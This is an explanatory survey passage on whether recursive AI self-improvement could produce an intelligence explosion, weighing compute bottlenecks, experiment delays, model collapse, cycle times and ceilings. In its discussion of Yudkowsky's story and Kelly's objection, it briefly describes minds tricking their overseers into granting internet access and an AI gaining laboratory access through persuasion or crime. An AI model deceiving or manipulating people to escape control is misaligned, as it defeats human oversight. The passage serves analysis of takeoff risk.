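In the row with σ = 0.83, labour's share starts at a half, so a 1 percent increase in labour raises research effort by half a percent. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2, which is higher than any of the central estimates for language models. After a thousandfold increase in labour, labour's share falls to a fifth, and r would have to be above 5.

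A growing supply of chips would keep progress going. If σ is below 1 and labour is abundant, the software level eventually grows r times as fast as computing power. An explosion would then require chip production to accelerate as well. Trammell and Korinek similarly find that, in the economy as a whole, automating production would raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not.

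### Evidence from AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, computing power and the cost of renting chips. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, that would suggest one can easily replace the other.

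The data fit this pattern and give a σ of 2.58. At that value, when the relative price of computing halves, a company uses about six times as much of it per employee. A lack of computing power would then not prevent an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the scale of the largest models, not just computing power in general. This version gives an estimated σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the company can also run more of these large experiments.

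The two versions disagree because computing got cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their scale became more expensive, even relative to wages. Meanwhile, a growing share of spending went to computing. This suggests that companies were replacing labour with computing if the relevant price is that of computing itself, but that they couldn't do without large experiments if it is the price of those experiments.

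Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption, and they warn that the estimate close to zero "could be badly wrong" as a result. It also means that once they control for training computing power, the ratio of computing power to labour can vary only with staff numbers.

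The estimate of 2.58 rests on better data, but taking the scale of the largest models into account changes the answer completely, which shouldn't happen if the simpler version is right. The estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, and calculating computing costs differently lowers it to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

### Fewer, smaller and better-chosen experiments

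The main reply to the bottleneck objection is that researchers need experiments, and better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on such models. Davidson therefore argues in his Forethought note that neither input to research would really stay fixed during a software explosion.

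This doesn't help if researchers have to test ideas on models near the frontier, which keep getting larger. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power over the past ten years. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, but he sees no sign that algorithmic progress slowed. That is a good argument against a σ of zero, because if σ were zero, more staff couldn't have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker against a value such as 0.7, since companies also hired many more researchers and ran many more small experiments.

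AI researchers could also get more from each experiment by designing it better, stopping it early if it is failing, or making its code run faster. They may be good at choosing which experiments to run. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. But if one experiment in twenty leads to a useful improvement, even perfect foresight would yield only twenty times as many improvements from the same number of experiments.

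Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times faster. These are only a few guesses, but they suggest that better researchers could speed up progress considerably, which economic estimates of σ don't account for. Davidson also doubts that those estimates apply to an intelligence explosion, because they mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.

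Small experiments work as a substitute only if their results carry over to large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases. But in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson reports that his team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and validate. If this holds generally, AI researchers confined to small experiments would tend to miss the most valuable ideas.

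Davidson thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would allow progress to become at least 32 times as fast. He puts the chance of a software explosion despite computing bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent, and defines an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. His range for σ relies heavily on his view that a lower speed limit is implausible, which he formed partly by talking to AI researchers. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

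Better data could settle some of this. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill of Epoch propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they innovate. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Few organisations can afford the second test, because checking a result at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run. A commenter on the post thought it would be more useful to study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its inability to keep learning on the job.

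Cunningham and colleagues list other inputs that could run short besides computing power for experiments: human labour, data, the chips that train the final model, and the chips that run the AI researchers. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among experiments, training and AI researchers, so each additional AI researcher leaves less computing power for experiments. Data may be less of a problem for AI research than for other fields. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028, but AI systems can generate some of their own training data by trying out changes to code and measuring the results.

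### When AI speeds up only part of the work

Software companies already use AI to speed up one part of a longer process. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before merging. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly average per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

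Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and removed the effects of company-wide changes, which gave a main estimate of a 1.46-fold increase. They consider this company's gains closer to an upper bound than an average because it did not limit spending on AI tools. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in code projects started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

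Code review then became a bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much work. The company responded mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise. This is a small example of AI automating the next bottleneck within months, though He and colleagues couldn't measure how much the extra code was worth.

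In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how AI tools affected both coding and software releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched developers who adopted the tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by up to 180 percent, but developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases (finished versions that people can install).

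The contrast between the 180 percent rise in commits and the 30 percent rise in releases is slightly exaggerated. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the figure for releases leaves out the most autonomous tools, because they can't publish software directly. Without those tools, commits rose by 140 percent, still far more than releases. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

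One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between the work AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, is 0.25. In a constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, that value would limit the gain from unlimited AI work to 26 percent. This is strong evidence that speeding up coding alone doesn't speed up software development by nearly as much.

The bottleneck argument applies fairly well to AI research today, where people still choose the questions, judge the results and coordinate the work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports the view of Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, that AI research consists of many skills that each take real-world experience to learn, such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising and coordinating dozens of parallel projects. If AI masters coding long before these other skills, faster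 coding will bring only modest gains.

The evidence applies less well to a fully automated laboratory. An app needs to find users to succeed, but an AI company can use a better training method as soon as it has tested it. More importantly, the σ of 0.25 applies when AI work has to wait for human effort, and that limit disappears once AI can do the human part too. The studies of software developers don't measure σ between AI labour and computing power, because writing an app doesn't require training a new model to test each idea.

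## What reasoning cannot settle without experiment and action

A laboratory that automated every human task would still have to run experiments, and some take years. The technology writer Kevin Kelly based an objection on this in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Kelly (2017) repeated the criticism in a longer essay on superhuman AI.

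He argues, for example, that no intelligence could work out how cells age by reading all the existing scientific literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain the necessary data. Somebody has to do experiments, and the results often contradict one another, which calls for more experiments. Experiments in living organisms can take months or years, since nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.

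In the 2008 essay, Kelly predicts that "not much" would happen the day after a superhuman AI appears. He mocks a scenario in which the new AI takes over the internet's unused computers within hours, solves protein folding in a few more, and emails rush orders to laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced technology.

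He objects mainly to the idea of instant discoveries. He has no doubt that a superhuman AI would speed up science, but he doesn't estimate by how much, so his argument is compatible with medicine advancing several times as fast as it does now.

Part of the scenario looks less silly than it did in 2008, now that AlphaFold 2 can predict the shapes of many proteins. But AlphaFold 2 depended on structures that laboratories had already measured, which supports Kelly's point about data.

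CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* replies to Kelly's 2017 essay and finds its case against superhuman AI unconvincing. One can agree with the reply and still expect that superhuman machines would have to wait for the results of experiments.

### The speed of learning from the world

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to the whole economy in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. In slides on the essay, Narayanan argues that AI systems have finished learning from the internet and now have to learn by doing.

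Self-driving cars show how slow learning from real-world experience can be. They took far longer to develop than people expected because so many unusual situations come up on the road, according to Prospect. Suppose a certain dangerous situation arises once in a million miles. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a day meets it about every ten days, and needs almost three years to meet it a hundred times. Faster thinking doesn't shorten that time. More cars would, but a company can't safely put many more on the road until they handle such situations well.

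Organisations take time to change too. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote talk, Narayanan describes how factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators and leaving everything else as it was. The benefits came only after they reorganised their factories around the assembly line, which took 40 years.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't think recursive self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design can't remove the external bottlenecks to "building and deploying powerful AI systems". Their evidence mostly concerns deployment, but the bottlenecks to building matter much more for recursive self-improvement. If a hospital takes ten years to adopt an AI system, its patients benefit later, but an AI company can still test a new training method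 next week.

### Yudkowsky's story about the flickering stars

Yudkowsky made the opposing case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one each second, with each flicker carrying one bit of information. After a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, and the flickering stops for ten years. They work out that the bits form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A second picture shows that some of the objects move, and a third lets physicists correct their equations of motion. After that, each new picture looks roughly as they expect.

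The alien senders turn out to be slow and not very bright. Humans eventually trick them into granting internet access, read their physics papers and get their laboratories to make molecules that assemble into tiny machines. This takes the humans half a billion years, which is three days for the aliens.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

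He accepts that one bit can't, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Ten bits can therefore at best pick out one of about a thousand equally likely hypotheses, and twenty bits one of about a million. But 4.2 million bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from a set so large that its size is a number with more than 1.2 million digits. The amount of data in the story is therefore no obstacle, but it is harder to know whether the data contain anything relevant to the hypotheses one wants to compare.

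### Four limits on thinking

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, considers a video of two falling apples. Both accelerate downwards and neither moves visibly towards the other. To a viewer who has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence against Newton's claim that all masses attract one another.

The gravitational attraction between the apples is far too weak for a webcam to detect. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (The essay gives a tenth of that because it doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. To measure such a force between two balls, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. More frames of falling apples would help little,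 because the two-thousandth frame repeats the earlier ones.

The essay also invites readers to deduce general relativity from a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics. The programs that produced them used neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's, so the pictures are consistent with a world where neither theory is true.

A commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* defended Yudkowsky, guessing that general relativity or quantum field theory would fit into less than a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes. Another commenter answered that a hypothesis about the images also has to describe the camera, the planet and the apples, which takes far more space than the laws of physics. Yudkowsky's literal claim may still be right, because he said only that the reasoner would consider general relativity. But the reasoner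 couldn't rely on general relativity to build anything until it could tell it apart from rival theories.

The physics papers are a better argument for Yudkowsky than the apple. The people in his story learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did, and something similar has happened on Earth. In 1915, Einstein used general relativity to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. Kelly is therefore wrong to say that physicists a thousand times smarter would know nothing new without a collider. They might find a good deal in old data. No one knows how much, but it depends on what earlier experimenters happened to record.

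Chaotic systems impose a different limit, because tiny errors in measuring them grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only twenty days. To predict the temperature a year ahead to within one degree, forecasters would need to know today's to within about 10^−55 degrees, a precision that extra intelligence can't supply.

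In his keynote, Narayanan claims that a surprising number of tasks resemble weather prediction, and that people are already close to the limit on them. He gives little evidence for this, and even three-day weather forecasts have kept improving with more computing power, according to Thompson and colleagues' figures. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* makes a more testable version of the claim, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. It adds that the limit can move, for example if pollsters collect better data. Chaos also limits prediction more than control, as when a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather.

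In most of Kelly's examples, the limit is physical waiting time. Narayanan says that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Kelly expects simulations to help only somewhat, because they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and researchers still have to test them against reality. Some omissions are harmless. Astronomers can predict an eclipse decades ahead while leaving out almost everything about the Moon except its motion. In biology, though, researchers need experiments to find out which details they can safely leave out.

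Intelligence can reduce the number of rounds of experiments, even if each round takes as long as before. If a research group needs ten one-year rounds, an AI that chooses better experiments might need three, or run several rounds at the same time. But a trial that measures five-year survival still takes five years.

The fourth limit is access to equipment and people. In *That Alien Message*, thinking alone isn't enough for the humans. They also need the aliens' laboratories and one gullible alien to mix the contents of some vials, and they get this help through hacking and deception. A clever AI might therefore obtain access through money, persuasion or crime, but it couldn't make cells divide faster by those means.

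### Experiments that run on computers

Kelly extends his criticism to self-improvement, arguing that thinking about intelligence isn't enough to create more of it, and that inventing new kinds of minds also takes experiments, data, and trial and error. AI researchers would mostly agree, but their experiments run on computers, which changes how strong the objection is.

Suppose a biologist studying ageing thinks for a month and then waits a year for an experiment. Thinking a thousand times faster cuts the cycle from thirteen months to twelve. Suppose an AI researcher also thinks for a month, but then trains a test model for a week. The same speed-up cuts this cycle from about five weeks to one. AI research can also produce more efficient training methods that shorten later experiments, while discoveries about ageing rarely do this so directly.

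| Limit | Elsewhere in science | In AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information | Existing papers don't explain how cells age | Researchers can often get the missing data by training another model |
| Chaos | Nobody can forecast the weather a year ahead | Details differ between training runs, but the average error follows a fairly predictable curve |
| Waiting time | Clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years | Small tests take hours or days, and better software shortens them |
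| Access | Physicists need colliders, and doctors need patients | Companies already have computers, but more chips require factories |

The thinkism objection is strong against predictions that AI would cure cancer within days of becoming superhuman. It is much weaker against the claim that AI could quickly make AI research more efficient, although a shortage of computing power for experiments may still slow that down. Software could begin to improve very fast while hospitals and power stations stay much the same.

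Narayanan concedes in *What will be left for us to work on?* that some aspects of AI performance, such as speed and efficiency, are easy to check, and that self-improvement might greatly improve them in the near term. The software level in the growth models of earlier sections measures this kind of efficiency. He doubts that creativity would improve in the same way, because nobody has a clear test for it.

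The physical world still limits the loop wherever it needs more hardware. Companies take years to build a chip factory, and even a finished factory takes months to make a modern chip. An AI could design a better chip in an afternoon and still have to wait months for it. If software improvements alone can sustain the loop, this delay matters little at first. If r, the returns to research effort, is below 1 with a fixed supply of chips, the pace of progress depends on factories, and Kelly's objection applies in full.

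Some research skills have no automatic check. A program can measure whether a new method trains a model faster, but it can't easily measure whether a research question is worth asking or whether a surprising result means what its discoverers think. People often find out only when a project succeeds or fails months later, and an AI that learns from the same outcomes has to wait for them too.

Narayanan's group is testing such skills by giving AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem that researchers have already worked on but not yet published. The agents can't find the answer online, and the researchers have already thought about the problem for months when they judge the agents' work. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two such tests in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected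 both results. Two cases can't settle much, though they fit the view that AI is better at the parts of research a computer can check.

### Training on a model's own output

When developers repeatedly train models only on what earlier models wrote, the models usually get worse, a problem known as model collapse. This suggests that an AI couldn't learn everything it needs from its own output and would still have to wait for results from the real world.

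When models learn only from other models' output, rare words and facts disappear first, and nothing in the process restores them. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of a language, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a text of 1,000 words. There is a 37 percent chance that the word doesn't appear (0.999^1000). If it doesn't, a new model that learns only from this text will never use the word, and neither will any model that learns only from the new model's output.

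In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on its output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about old church buildings produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a tenth of the original articles, the damage was minor.

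Developers can avoid the worst of model collapse by keeping their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed linear regression, a simple statistical model. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the output is added to the real data instead, the error never exceeds about 1.64 (π²/6) times its starting value. Keeping the data prevents collapse, but a self-improvement loop needs the error to fall.

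To improve by training on its own output, a system needs an outside check that separates good output from bad. The rules of Go did this for AlphaGo Zero by determining who won each game. A program that runs a piece of code or verifies a proof does the same for a language model, which can generate many attempts and train on those that pass.

The checker has to be very reliable if the problems are hard. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1 percent of the wrong ones. If a model solves 20 percent of the problems, about 96 percent of the accepted answers are correct, which makes them good training material. If it solves only one in a thousand, about 91 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. Code that measures training speed may be reliable enough even then, but a person or another AI who grades research proposals probably isn't. A model seldom solves problems at the frontier of research,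 so a self-improvement loop would most need a reliable checker there.

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Yunzhen Feng and colleagues prevented the decline with imperfect checks in two experiments, one on matrix calculations and one on news summaries.

### Mathematics and an enzyme

Progress has been extraordinarily fast in mathematics, where answers can be easy to check without a laboratory or clinical trial. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can verify. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in June 2026 and reduced their number from 50 to 43, but the corrections can't plausibly explain most of the increase.

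In the same month, Anthropic said its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. *The New York Times* then reported a different account of the discovery's origin from a group in Copenhagen, which says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If that is right, Claude's contribution depended on laboratory results that it couldn't have reached by thinking. It might still have noticed something the group had missed, or saved months of further work, but the two accounts don't give enough detail to divide the credit. They do suggest that a discovery in biology can look very fast when timed from when the AI joins, but take at least four years when the experiments are included.

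## How long each cycle takes and where improvement ends

Waiting for results also changes the mathematics of self-improvement. The growth equation behind the threshold for r treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain in the software level immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, researchers have to find an improvement, test it and often train a new model before they benefit from it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can be singular (infinite by a fixed date).

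His example is a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. The sound has to travel back to the microphone before the system can amplify it again. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. A continuous equation describes steps this short well enough, but a cycle of AI research can take months or years.

### Improvement in steps

Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square. If it grows continuously, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. Now suppose the same gains arrive only at the end of each year. Capability is then 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five. The doubling time falls from a year to about five weeks, so this is still an intelligence explosion, but capability is finite at every date.

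No loop with a fixed generation time can produce singular growth, however large the gain per cycle, because only a finite number of cycles fit in before a given date and each adds a finite amount. Shortening the cycles doesn't help if they can never get shorter than some minimum.

Ord proves that singular growth in such a loop requires two things:

1. **The generation times must have a finite sum.** Cycles of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, take two years in total. Cycles of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year shrink too slowly. More than 12,000 of them fit into ten years, but infinitely many would take for ever.
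2. **The gains must add up without bound.** They may shrink, but not too fast. Gains of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on eventually pass any level, while gains of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on never add up to more than 1.

Far exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability has 620 digits after just over two years, but growth is never singular because the cycles shorten too slowly. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. This growth is singular, but capability is only about 70 after fifty years and becomes infinite after about a hundred. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it would be in the meantime.

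### The threshold for r with a delay

Ord's result might seem to undermine the condition that r, the returns to research effort, must be above 1. Adding a delay to Jones's equation shows that it doesn't. Suppose the AI researchers keep the abilities they had at the start of a cycle, and their discoveries improve them only at the end. With computing power fixed, each cycle changes the software level according to this rule:

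(new A)^β = (old A)^β + k × (old A)^λ

Here k is a constant that depends on the length of the cycle and the available computing power. If r is above 1, the last term eventually dominates and each cycle raises A to roughly the power r, so the number of doublings per cycle keeps growing. If r is below 1, each cycle eventually brings a smaller percentage gain than the one before.

A fixed delay in each cycle prevents the software level, A, from becoming infinite in finite time, but progress still accelerates. In the earlier case with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, if a cycle takes a year and the first one doubles A, then A passes a thousand times its starting value in the eighth year. In the fifteenth year it reaches about 150 million times its starting value and is doubling in less than four months. Without the delay, A would already have become infinite by then.

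### Solomonoff's model

In Ord's simplified version of Ray Solomonoff's model, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The model meets both of Ord's conditions because the cycles add up to four years and the speed doubles in each one.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that human computer scientists double computing power per dollar every four years, and that people then spend a constant amount each year on AI systems that join the research. If the first year's spending buys as much research capacity as the entire human community has, his equations make capacity infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5, so cutting spending by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long.

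Solomonoff didn't expect an infinite result. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and that this one depended on engineers continuing to find new technologies to make computing cheaper. But he thought it very likely that the research community would become at least a hundred times as large within the 11 years.

In his equations, people can also use better computers as soon as they are invented. The table shows what happens to Ord's version if each cycle still doubles computing speed but has a minimum length.

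| Shortest possible cycle | Speed after 4 years | After 5 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | no finite value | – | – |
| One month | 64 times | about 260,000 times | about a billion times |
| Three months | 32 times | 512 times | about 8,000 times |
| One year | 8 times | 16 times | 32 times |

For more than three years and ten months, progress with a one-month minimum cycle length is identical to progress with no minimum. Nobody could distinguish the two, even with perfectly accurate measurements from that period. This is why Ord warns about measurements over a limited range. Whether growth is singular depends on every later cycle, including those nobody has seen yet.

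A rising growth rate doesn't prove that growth is hyperbolic, meaning that it would become infinite at a finite date. If capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, then 30 percent and so on, it would be about 310 times as high after a year. It would eventually overtake every exponential curve, but it would still be finite at every date. Someone who knew only the standard growth models might mistake this for hyperbolic growth.

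Ord therefore recommends also looking at how the returns to research are changing, and at how far and how fast companies can shorten the loop. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### How short the cycles can get

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some cycles already take only seconds, as when an AI rewrites its scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and organise its work). But there is a limit to how much a better scaffold can help an unchanged model. Better training methods for large models take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

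*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops by what the AI systems improve. For each, it estimates the main delay, how much improvement is possible before reaching physical limits, and the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation.

| What AI improves | Main delay in each cycle | Possible further gain in effective compute | Chance of acceleration, including the loops above |
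|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a model | 10^13 times | about 50% |
| Chip technology | many months to make enough new chips | 10^6 times | about 75% |
| Chip production | years to build a factory | 10^5 times, or 10^14 with all the Sun's energy | about 90% |

The percentages are the authors' judgements and do not account for obstacles such as regulation and war. If they are roughly right, the explosion most likely to be possible is also the slowest to start, because factories must be built first.

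These delays could shrink. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, a company can train an equally good model in half the time. But if it uses the saving to train a better model instead, it gives up the shorter cycle. Ord notes that Eth and Davidson considered a series of improvements that each shorten the next cycle, but didn't suggest that the series could continue indefinitely.

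### Where improvement could stop

Even a loop with very short cycles will eventually run out of improvements. Thorstad uses computer chips to show how physical limits can end rapid growth. Packing more transistors into the same area has greatly increased the energy that flows through it, and too much energy makes a circuit overheat. The best circuits in a 2019 paper he cites have transistors only about ten atoms wide, and quantum effects make smaller ones harder to control. New chip factories also cost billions of dollars. He grants that engineers may find ways around such limits, but expects growth to slow while they look, and perhaps afterwards too.

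This is a good reason to doubt that transistors can keep shrinking at the old pace. It is a much weaker reason to doubt progress in AI as a whole, because companies can also build more chips or write more efficient software. Thorstad shows that limits exist but doesn't estimate how far away they are.

A limit on one technology may also be far below the limit on intelligence. Ord points out that even the best possible silicon chip may be much worse than physics allows, and that the best possible neural network may use computing power less efficiently than some other kind of AI. Training data could also limit progress, because much of what people know is hard to put into words or depends on a particular situation. A self-improving AI might therefore become extremely good at some tasks and stay mediocre at others. Different intelligence explosions could also end at different levels, since a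 flaw in the first system could stop progress early.

An AI system could reach infinity on some measures without being remarkable. For example, if it stopped making mistakes on the kinds of tasks in METR's tests, its time horizon would be infinite, but it might still learn slowly, lack creativity or fail at harder tasks.

### How far away the limits of software are

The estimate of 13 orders of magnitude for software means that the same chips could eventually do the work of ten trillion times as many, a gain of about 43 doublings. Davidson and colleagues also express this gain in generations of OpenAI's GPT models. A thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently been enough for a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so 13 orders of magnitude would allow about four more such jumps.

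Nobody has measured this distance. Davidson and Houlden needed a figure for the limits of software efficiency for *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, and Davidson explained in a comment on the paper how they got it. He interviewed people about ways software could become more efficient than the human brain, asked them to guess how large the gains might be, and had others review the results. Some guesses concerned specific improvements. Another part of the estimate, which he called "especially ungrounded", covers improvements nobody has thought of yet. He agreed that the true uncertainty is much greater than the paper's simulations assumed.

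Even if software can improve by only half as many orders of magnitude as estimated, its efficiency could rise about three-million-fold. But AI researchers might not achieve these gains quickly, because r could drop below 1 well before software reaches its limit.

### A possible course of events

Putting the two kinds of limit together, Ord describes an explosion in four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
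2. AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter, so growth speeds up.
3. The cycles reach their minimum length, and capability grows exponentially at a much faster, machine pace.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Only the second phase is an intelligence explosion in the sense of shrinking doubling times, but the third could still be far more eventful. If each cycle doubles software efficiency, the 43 doublings take about eleven years at three months per cycle, or three years and seven months at one month per cycle.

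The third phase depends on every cycle multiplying capability by the same factor, which Ord considers plausible but doesn't try to prove. If r stayed above 1, the gains per cycle would grow and doubling times would keep shrinking even after the cycles stopped getting shorter. If r were below 1, growth would slow before reaching any ceiling.

Growth may also slow very little before most of the improvement is over. In the standard equation for growth that levels off, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling a system has reached, so a system at a tenth of its ceiling grows only 10 percent slower than it would without one. On the 13-orders-of-magnitude estimate, about 40 of the 43 doublings would be over by then.

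### Whether a ceiling answers the worry

A ceiling on improvement answers the worry about AI far beyond human control only if it is close to the human level. Gwern argues that the worry stands as long as improvement ends somewhere above us. Any ceiling rules out infinite intelligence, but hardly anyone predicts that. Thorstad's physical constraints don't place the ceiling near the human level, and Davidson's interviews are weak evidence that it is very high. Even a low ceiling would leave the weak version of the hypothesis largely intact, because that version predicts a burst of rapid progress, not growth through many orders of magnitude.

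Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, according to the summary of an interview Rob Wiblin recorded with him in July 2026. But even a constant speed-up could be dangerous, so he lists limits on monthly capability increases among the possible safeguards in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

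## Takeoff models that combine these factors

Diminishing returns, scarce computing power, slow cycles and ceilings affect the self-improvement loop at the same time, and whether one of them stops an intelligence explosion depends on how strong the others are. Several researchers have therefore combined them in mathematical models, chosen a value or range for each, and calculated how fast AI would improve.

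### Davidson's compute-centric model

Cunningham and colleagues credit Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy with an early formal model of takeoff. Its central quantity is the effective compute used to train an AI system. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of cognitive tasks. It then does some of the research on software and chips, and some of the work in the rest of the economy, which makes effective compute grow faster. Companies also keep buying more chips.

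Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was 2.9 years, with an 80 percent interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. He thought it about 65 percent likely that software improvements alone would make software efficiency double faster each time for a while. His best guess was that software would become 100 to 1,000 times as efficient during this phase.

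The length of takeoff depends heavily on how much more training the last tasks require, which nobody knows. Suppose AI that can do every task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do a fifth of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. If help from AI raises that to thirtyfold a year, it lasts 2.7 years. If the gap is a millionfold instead, takeoff lasts about four years even at that faster rate.

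Davidson also left out shortages of training data, and he assumed that people could switch immediately to other work once AI took over their tasks. Both simplifications make takeoff look faster than it would probably be.

### A software explosion with fixed chips

Davidson and Houlden's simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts later, when AI can already do all AI research. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. They keep computing power fixed from then on and choose four numbers:

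- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research effort.** The value of r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **The distance to the ceiling.** Software can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient.
- **The value of extra labour, p.** Doubling research labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p.

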